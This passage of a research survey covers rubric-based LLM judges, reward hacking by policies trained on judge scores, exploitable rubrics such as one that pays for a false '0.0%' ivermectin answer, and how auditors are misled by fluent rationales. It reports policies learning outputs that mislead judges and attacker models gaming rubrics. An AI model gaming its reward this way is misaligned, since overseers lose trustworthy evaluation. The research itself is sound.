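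The two models learn in turns. While the writer stays fixed, the judge learns to pick the preferred response, with an extra reward for addressing every criterion. Then the judge stays fixed, and the writer gets a reward of 1 if the judge picks the preferred response using its rubric and 0 if it doesn't. The writer doesn't see the responses, so it can't tailor its rubric to them, but it can learn wording that suits this judge. Xu and colleagues don't reward it for writing criteria that a person would interpret the same way the judge does.

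*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents Auto-Rubric, the method furthest from free judgment. Auto-Rubric also starts from pairs of responses. For each pair, a model writes criteria meant to explain the preference, tests whether a judge using them picks the preferred response, and revises them if not. Auto-Rubric then condenses the criteria into one set for later queries.

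To avoid near-duplicates, the method represents each criterion as an embedding and picks the set R with the highest coding rate:

C = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²|R|))

E contains the embeddings, |R| is the number of criteria, I is the identity matrix and ε sets how finely the measure distinguishes meanings. If the embeddings have length 1 and ε² = 0.5, a single criterion has a rate of ½ log 3, or about 0.55. Adding an exact copy leaves the rate at 0.55, while adding a criterion whose embedding is at right angles to the first raises it to ½ log 4, or about 0.69. The method adds whichever criterion raises the rate most and stops when the gain becomes too small.

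After 70 pairs, about 60 criteria remained, which the researchers organised under five headings. With these criteria, Qwen3-8B scored 80.91 percent on RewardBench2, 6.54 points more than without them. A scalar reward model of the same size, trained on 26 million pairs, scored 78.20 percent.

Xie and colleagues also measure each criterion's contribution by removing it and recording the drop in accuracy. An auditor can use this to see which criteria the judge could do without. Because the set is reusable, however, it can't specify which three risks a particular summary must name.

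| System | Written before seeing the responses? | Same for all responses? | Reviewable before use? | Kept for later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM | No | Within one sample | No | Only if someone logs it |
| RM-R1 | No | Within one pair | No | Only if someone logs it |
| CDRRM | No | Within one pair | In principle | Only if someone logs it |
| OpenRubrics | No | Within one pair | In principle | Can be |
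| Rubric-ARM | Yes | Can be | Yes | While the judge trains |
| Auto-Rubric | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"In principle" means that the rubric exists as a separate text before the judge uses it, so a person could read it first. Nobody is likely to do so during training, because new responses arrive constantly. Liu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-GRM could also write and store its principles in advance, but they describe writing them from both the query and the responses, so the answer to the first question would still be no.

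### How generated criteria compare with human ones

Criteria written in advance can still be bad. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this matters by keeping the judge the same and changing only the source of the rubric. It contains 1,147 difficult pairs of responses, including many in which the worse response is longer, better formatted or more confident. Annotators who had not seen the responses wrote yes-or-no criteria for each query, usually four to six.

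| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The judges were much better at applying good criteria than at coming up with them. All seven judges tested scored 22 to 28 points higher with human rubrics than with their own, on a test where guessing would score 50 percent. The researchers chose pairs that mislead judges, so the gap is probably smaller on everyday queries.

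Extra computation didn't help. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0 to 46.8 percent as the number of sampled rubrics rose from 4 to 32, and rounds of revision made little difference. By contrast, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4 percent with just two criteria drawn at random from each human rubric, and 85.3 percent with eight.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the generated criteria with the human ones. Depending on the method, generated rubrics recovered 26 to 54 percent of the human criteria, and 54 to 76 percent of the generated criteria matched no human criterion. They call the unmatched criteria hallucinations, which seems too harsh, since a criterion can be reasonable even if the annotators didn't think of it. The human criteria missing from the generated rubrics are a bigger problem.

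In one example, a user wants Java code that converts SQL queries into MongoDB queries "to handle all the cases". This isn't feasible, and the human rubric requires a response to say so and specify which cases it covers. The generated rubric instead requires a particular library and programming pattern, so it passes a response that falsely claims to handle every case and fails one that states its limits.

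An auditor could easily approve that generated rubric, because each item looks like something an experienced programmer might ask for. The auditor would find the fault only by noticing that no item covers whether the task is possible.

The largest differences were on safety. Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly in 25.3 percent of the safety pairs with its own rubrics and in 91.3 percent with human rubrics. The category has only about 80 pairs, but a 66-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. According to the researchers, the human rubrics specified when to refuse, and the models failed to propose such criteria.

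Human rubrics didn't remove every error. In one case, the rubric required a complete code replacement. The judge noted that response B failed this requirement but chose B anyway for its better explanation. In another case, both responses met every criterion, and the judge picked one for its "healthy hydration practices", which weren't in the rubric. A fixed formula would have prevented the second decision by returning a tie.

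### A readable rubric that rewards a false answer

*ImpossibleRubrics*, a benchmark of questions that the supplied evidence can't answer, contains the clearest case of a bad standard written out in full. One question requires a single, definite probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The evidence includes no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain results for hospital patients, so an honest answer has to explain that the evidence doesn't support any such number.

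Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric for this question with seven criteria worth 100 points. One criterion gives 20 points for stating that the probability of preventing infection is 0.0 percent, on the grounds that no trials exist. This treats a lack of evidence as evidence of no effect. Another model, told to score as highly as possible, answered "0.0%" and received 100 points, while the honest answer received 36.

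This rubric does well on the four questions. Sonnet wrote it before seeing any answers, the judge applied it to both, and a person could have reviewed and kept it. The decision is also legible, because an auditor can find the 20-point criterion and see that an answer declining to give a number gets none of the 30 points for precision and for avoiding uncertain language. The auditor can tell what would have changed the score and which lines to edit without a rationale from the judge. A scalar reward model that preferred the false answer would have provided none of this information.

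So a readable but wrong standard is worth having only if someone competent reads it before training, because the policy learns the same falsehood whether or not the criterion is in plain English. Reading it may not be enough, because Sonnet's notes to the grader call 0.0 percent "the only defensible packet-faithful answer", which could reassure a hurried reviewer.

To see how common such rubrics are, the researchers had 11 models write rubrics for 150 of these questions. An attacking model then read each rubric and wrote an answer a*, which a judge J scored against an honest answer a₀. A rubric counts as exploited if

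J(a*) ≥ J(a₀) and a* makes a claim that the evidence doesn't support

The attacker exploited 8 percent of the rubrics written by Claude Opus 5, the lowest rate, and 26 percent of those written by GPT-5.4-mini, the highest. Stronger models generally wrote safer rubrics. On 45 questions chosen for their difficulty, the rates ranged from 36 to 98 percent, but the attacker never exploited rubrics that followed a prepared statement of what the evidence allows. Telling the rubric writer to reward faithful use of the evidence helped, but the attacker still exploited 22, 36 and 49 percent of the rubrics that three leading models wrote for the hard questions.

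These rates depend on which model checks whether the answers are false. For the same 45 rubrics, answers and scores, the exploitation rate was 33 percent with one checker, 67 percent with another and 76 percent with a third. Unlike the attacker, a policy in training doesn't see the rubric, but it gets many attempts to find what the rubric rewards.

Reviewing generated rubrics by hand takes a long time. OpenRubrics contains about 35,600 examples, so reading them all at two minutes per rubric would take nearly 1,200 hours, compared with an afternoon for Auto-Rubric's 60 criteria. A reader would need more than two minutes to catch the mistake about ivermectin.

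A review also covers only the text that the reviewer saw. In ImpossibleRubrics, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 hard questions. On 27 of those questions, the attacker succeeded against some of the rubrics and failed against others. If a developer approves one of these rubrics but lets the model write a new one for the next training step, the approved rubric is no longer in use.

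## What the rubric and the reasoning each add in training and in checking

Suppose a developer approves one rubric for each prompt and uses it throughout training. The judge could still score with or without writing out its reasoning first, so the developer needs to know what the rubric and the reasoning each add to the other. Researchers can test this by adding or removing one of them while keeping everything else the same. Most such experiments measure the judge's accuracy, and a few also measure whether the policy learns to hack the reward. Hardly any measure whether a person can check the judge's decisions, which can't be inferred from good results on accuracy or hacking.

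### Rubrics and reasoning in the same training setup

To see when a policy is hacking its reward, researchers need a second evaluation of its responses. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a 2026 study from Meta and Yale, Liu, Yu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge. It reasons at length and scores each response from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller judges, Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce its scores on about 164,000 examples.

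Each small judge then supplied the rewards for training policies with GRPO, and the reference judge scored the policies' responses to 1,000 new prompts. If the small judge's scores keep rising while the reference judge's scores fall, the policy is exploiting the small judge.

Some of the small judges learned to output only a score. Others first learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning as well as its scores, then practised with GRPO. In this second stage, a judge that gave the score ŝ when the reference score was s earned

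r = 1 − (ŝ − s)²/81

A miss by three points costs a ninth of the reward, and a miss by nine costs all of it.

In the rubric test, the reference judge wrote criteria for each prompt, and a 14-billion-parameter judge that doesn't reason received them both while learning to score and while rewarding the policy. Before the judge was trained to score, the rubrics raised its agreement with the reference judge from 41.73 to 60.90, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. After training, they raised it only from 87.82 to 89.72, probably because the judge had already learned much of their content from the scores.

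| Small judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Reference judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Rise, then fall |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.72 | Rise, then fall |
| 4B, reasoning learned by GRPO alone | 85.10 | Never get high |
| 8B, reasoning learned by GRPO alone | 85.99 | Never get high |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the reference judge | 85.94 | Keep rising |
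| 8B, reasoning learned from the reference judge | 89.34 | Keep rising |

The judge with rubrics has the highest agreement in the table, yet the policies trained on its scores hacked the reward much like those trained without rubrics. The two 4-billion-parameter judges differ by less than a point in agreement, but the policies trained on their scores turned out very differently. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that judges that output no reasoning can match human labels about as well as judges that reason. But agreement on a fixed set of responses is weak evidence of how a judge will perform once a policy starts searching for its weaknesses. Lai and colleagues also found that, of two judges, the more accurate one trained the policy that collapsed.

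Liu and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter judges to reason for about 43, 200 or 982 tokens, and agreement rose with length, from 79.88 to 85.99 to 89.34. Policies trained with the 43-token judge hacked the reward more severely than those trained with the 200-token judge. For judges that wrote no reasoning, increasing their size only delayed the hacking.

The reasoning judges didn't prevent reward hacking either. The policies trained with them earned high scores from the reference judge with outputs that mislead language-model judges. The researchers were using the reference judge to detect reward hacking, so the training looked successful until one read the responses.

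The experiment is weaker evidence about rubrics in general. The judge gave one overall score instead of a verdict on each criterion, so it could ignore a criterion without leaving any sign. The main experiments also don't include a reasoning judge with a rubric, so they can't show whether reasoning and a rubric work better together.

### What an auditor of those runs could have seen

Nobody in this experiment read a rubric or a reasoning trace to check a score. The agreement figures and the policies' scores would have been the same even if no one but the judge could have understood either text, so neither result measures legibility.

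An auditor of the run with rubrics would have had each prompt's criteria, the response and a score, which was close to 9 late in training. If a response plainly failed the criteria and still got a 9, the auditor could conclude that the judge wasn't following the rubric. A dozen such responses might be enough reason to stop the run. But the single score wouldn't show which criteria the judge had misjudged.

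With a reasoning judge, the auditor would have had almost 1,000 tokens of reasoning about each response. If faithful, that reasoning would show why the judge reached its decision, but not what a good response to the particular prompt should contain. An auditor who read the reasoning before the response could easily be persuaded by it.

The auditor would also have had far too much reasoning to read. Training ran for up to 1,200 steps with at least 1,024 responses per step, which comes to more than a billion tokens of reasoning. The auditor would have had to choose a sample and could have used the criteria to help, for example by selecting high-scoring responses that fail a simple check.

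### When problem-specific rubrics reduced hacking

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) got a better result from rubrics with *AutoRubric*, a method unrelated to the Autorubric framework or Auto-Rubric, both described earlier. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on problems with images, such as geometry questions. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a policy can derive 11, switch to 20 without explanation and get the full reward because 20 is correct.

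To build a rubric, the researchers sampled eight attempts at each problem. When more than three were correct, a language model listed the steps those attempts had in common, which gave about 3.5 criteria per problem. A judge then checked each response for these steps, and the reward was

r = λ · (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) + (1 − λ) · (share of criteria met)

where λ sets how much the answer counts. Besides ordinary accuracy, the researchers report strict accuracy, which counts a correct answer only if another model finds that the response's own reasoning leads to it.

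| Training reward | Accuracy | Strict accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 49.04% | 45.24% | 3.80 |
| Answer only | 53.75% | 47.06% | 6.69 |
| Answer and judge, no problem-specific rubrics | 53.11% | 49.43% | 3.68 |
| Answer and judge with problem-specific rubrics | 55.26% | 53.24% | 2.02 |

The gap is the share of problems where the model gives the right answer but its reasoning doesn't support it. Training on answers alone widened the gap from 3.80 to 6.69 points, which is a mild form of reward hacking. Adding a judge without problem-specific rubrics returned the gap to about its starting level, and adding the rubrics narrowed it to 2.02 points. The rubrics also raised ordinary accuracy by about two points, whereas the judge without them did no better than training on answers alone. These figures are averages over five benchmarks, and the paper gives no intervals.

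It isn't clear why rubrics helped here and not in the Meta and Yale study. Jia and colleagues had known answers to build on, their criteria named concrete steps, and a formula averaged the verdicts. The other study used open-ended prompts and one overall score. Any of these differences could explain this, and neither paper varies them one at a time.

For someone checking a decision, a list of expected steps is easy to use but can mislead when a student or a model solves the problem another way. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026), independent reviewers checked 3,851 grades that an AI system had given using a rubric, and judged 10.67 percent of its evaluations incorrect. Apart from misreading handwriting, the system mainly erred by taking marks off valid methods that the rubric didn't list and by being too lenient with answers that went through the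 familiar steps with bad reasoning. The reviewers had the rubric, the score and the written feedback, so we can't tell from the study which of them exposed the mistakes.

### Taking the explanation away

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, removed the judge's explanation instead. Their test, SAGE, needs no human labels because it measures only whether a judge is consistent. The judge sees six answers to each of 650 questions and compares every pair in both orders. SAGE measures the share of pairs on which the verdict depends on the order, and the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit a ranking.

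A judge can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, whichever answer comes first. Its order-dependence is zero, but no ranking fits all three preferences. The smallest fix is to reverse one pair, which changes two verdicts because the judge compared each pair twice.

The usual prompt asks for a detailed explanation before the verdict. When the researchers asked for the verdict alone, judges generally became less consistent on the easy half of the test, where the answers come from models of very different ability. On the hard half, where one model wrote all six answers, as in a GRPO group, Qwen3-30B became 52 percent less consistent, while DeepSeek-V3 held steady or improved.

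Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker judges need the explanation and some of the strongest don't. That may be right, but Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3 are an odd illustration of it. With explanations, Qwen3-30B was the more consistent model on the hard questions. Its verdicts depended on presentation order for 41.3 percent of pairs, compared with at least 46 percent for either version of DeepSeek-V3 in the study.

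A fixed rubric also made judges more consistent on the hard questions. When each judge wrote one rubric per question and used it for all 15 pairs, order-dependence fell by 16.1 percent and the number of changes needed fell by 11.0 percent. The researchers infer that judges otherwise shift their criteria from pair to pair. If so, a fixed rubric helps an auditor, who can read one standard instead of piecing it together from 15 explanations.

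A judge that always prefers the longer answer would get perfect scores on both consistency measures without being accurate. But across the 13 judges tested, the more consistent ones tended to make fewer errors on questions with known answers, with rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.89. Nobody tested whether the explanations or the rubrics helped a reader find those errors.

### When people check the verdicts

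This work is slow for people even when they only compare answers. In the SAGE study, graduate-level annotators averaged 10.4 minutes per pair on the hard questions. When two of them saw the same pair in opposite orders, their verdicts conflicted 33.2 percent of the time.

A judge's reasons can make its evaluations easier to check, depending on their form. For *Evalet* (2025), ten people who had worked with language models reviewed a judge's evaluations of short horror stories and advertisements. Each task had one criterion, such as whether a story creates constant fear. The judge either attached a short reason to each relevant passage or highlighted the passages and gave one overall justification. In 15 minutes, participants found an average of 3.4 problems with the evaluations when each passage had its own reason and 2.3 when there was one overall justification.

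One participant moved on whenever a perfect score came with a sensible overall justification, and another didn't read the overall justifications because they seemed untrustworthy. Both reactions make the justifications useless for checking. The study was small, and it counted whatever participants considered a problem, so it doesn't show how many of the judge's errors they missed. Finding problems also didn't always make them easier to fix. When participants revised the advertising criterion, they corrected slightly more of the test cases with the passage-level reasons (77.0 percent against 72.7), but for the horror stories they corrected fewer (24.9 against 37.7).

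A larger Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), tested the parts of a rationale separately. People judged whether sentences written by an AI model were accurate, with help from an AI fact-checker that searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, saw different parts of this output. The main analysis covers 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was unsure and was right only 60.5 percent of the time.

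| What people saw | Their accuracy when the AI was right | Their accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly below 61.5% |

Quotations helped people when the fact-checker was right and didn't make them less accurate when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdicts made people more accurate on its correct answers but less accurate on its mistakes, which an auditor needs to catch. Reasoning without verdicts didn't cause a significant drop in accuracy. When the researchers repeated the test with more practised raters, the quotations no longer helped, and the full output with its confidence score made people less accurate overall. The main results don't compare how long people took with each kind of help.

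Other experiments also find that explanations can create misplaced trust. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people agreed with a model's answer more often when it came with an explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong. When the model's answer was wrong and came with an explanation but no sources, people answered correctly only 17.2 percent of the time.

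But explanations don't always have this effect. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. People who saw only the model's answer got 48.5 percent right, and people who also saw its explanation got 72.5 percent right, more than the model's own 60 percent. With explanations, they also overruled 47.5 percent of its wrong answers, the highest rate of any condition. An LSAT question contains everything needed to test an argument, whereas a fact-checker's claim may depend on a source the reader hasn't seen. If that explains the difference, a rationale should be safer when the auditor is judging whether a text is "clear to a non-specialist", since the text is in front of them, than when they are checking a sixty-page report for an invented claim.

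These experiments vary the reasons, while *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) comes closer to testing a written standard. The researchers extracted rules from the behaviour of judges that detect harmful content, then asked 18 people to predict a judge's verdicts on ten prompts after reading either these rules or rules from an older method. The group with the new rules got 60 percent right and the other group got 58 percent, which was not a significant difference. Guessing would get 50 percent. The new rules had matched the judges' verdicts on only 60 to 74 percent of the prompts in that dataset, and participants struggled to understand them. People still rated them as more useful than the older rules.

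Helpfulness ratings are a poor substitute for counting errors. In *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024), people rated an LLM judge's explanations as more helpful when the judge used a rubric than when it compared two responses, but that doesn't show they could catch more of its mistakes.

### A study that would separate the two texts

None of these experiments gives some people the criteria, others the rationale and others both. A study that did would need four groups, all with the same prompts, responses and rewards:

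| | No rationale | Rationale |
|---|---|---|
| **No criteria** | Response and reward only | Reasoning alone |
| **Criteria** | Rubric and verdicts | Rubric, verdicts and reasoning |

The researchers would need to know which verdicts are wrong, so they should plant the errors themselves. Some should come from a misread passage, some from a judge that applies a different standard and some from an irrelevant label. The criteria should range from word limits to clarity. A fifth group could get the rubric with quotations but no reasoning, because quotations did so well in the Google DeepMind study.

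People without the criteria can't say whether a verdict follows them, so the four groups also need a task they can all attempt. They could predict the judge's reward for a new response, which tests whether they understand the standard. Or they could predict how the reward would change if someone deleted a particular sentence, which tests whether they understand the decision.

The study should record the minutes spent, the share of wrong verdicts caught and the share of correct verdicts disputed. Overall accuracy could hide the most important result. Suppose 20 of 100 verdicts are wrong. An auditor with only the criteria catches 10 and wrongly disputes 8 correct verdicts, which makes 82 good decisions. An auditor who also has a rationale catches 8 and wrongly disputes 2, which makes 86. The rationale has made the auditor more accurate overall but worse at finding errors. *Justified or Just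 Convincing?* (2026) proposes a measure for a related purpose, testing whether justifications help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that people who saw a model's two candidate answers became 17.4 points more accurate when the model was right, but showed no significant gain when it was wrong. Participants should therefore record their own verdict before they see the judge's, at least on some items. Comparing their first and final verdicts would show how often they abandoned a correct verdict after seeing the judge's.

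### Automated auditors

Since nobody can read a billion tokens of reasoning, developers will want another model to check it. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) describes one such system, which compares groups of answers with their scores, rationales and rubric criteria. It flags mismatches and similar reasoning that was treated differently, so that an instructor can review them. Zhang and colleagues used a model for a narrower check, whether a judge's explanation logically supports its verdict on a criterion. That check would catch Haiku's confusion over the follow-up questions but miss the false objection to summary A's legal costs, because the objection fits the verdict.

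A plausible explanation may also lead an automated auditor to accept wrong answers. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models whether answers to questions about images were correct, changing only the accompanying explanation. The models rejected 42.4 percent of the wrong answers when given no explanation, but only 29.7 percent when given an ordinary, plausible one.

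They also rejected fewer of the correct answers, down from 23.3 to 12.6 percent, so overall accuracy fell by less than two points. To separate better judgment from greater willingness to agree, Cai and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(W) − z(C)

c = ½[z(W) + z(C)]

W is the share of wrong answers rejected, C is the share of correct answers rejected, and z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means the model is better at telling right from wrong, and a lower c means it accepts more answers of both kinds. Applied to the average rates above, the formulas give a d′ of 0.54 without explanations and 0.61 with them, while c falls from −0.46 to −0.84. The models had become much readier to accept an answer and hardly any better at judging it. (In the study's own analysis, which averages over individual models, the change in d′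 was not clearly different from zero.)

The content of the explanation mattered, since generic text with no specific support for the answer made the models slightly less accepting. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were exceptions and rejected more wrong answers when the answers came with explanations. Telling models to judge conservatively, or to answer the question themselves first, helped on average but not with every model.

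These models were judging answers, not auditing other judges, so the result applies to auditors only by analogy. But an auditor that reads a verdict alongside a fluent rationale is in much the same position. It would be safer for the auditor to apply the criterion to the response first, without the rationale, and read the rationale only if its verdict differs from the judge's. This wouldn't catch errors that both models make, so people would still have to check some of the cases where the models agree.

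The wording of the question also affects how well a model can judge an explanation. Arunkumar gave three language models explanations of refused requests and asked them to rate, among other things, whether the stated reasons were true. The models gave 84 to 89 percent of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, and these ratings were little better than chance at identifying the explanations that would help an applicant. Asked whether changing exactly the facts named would get the request approved, GPT-6 Luna ranked a useful explanation above a useless one 97 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for Gemma-4-31B and 67 percent for Qwen3.8-27B. The developer could similarly ask an auditor model whether summary A would pass if only the sentence about the loans were deleted, then delete it and rerun the judge to see whether the auditor was right.
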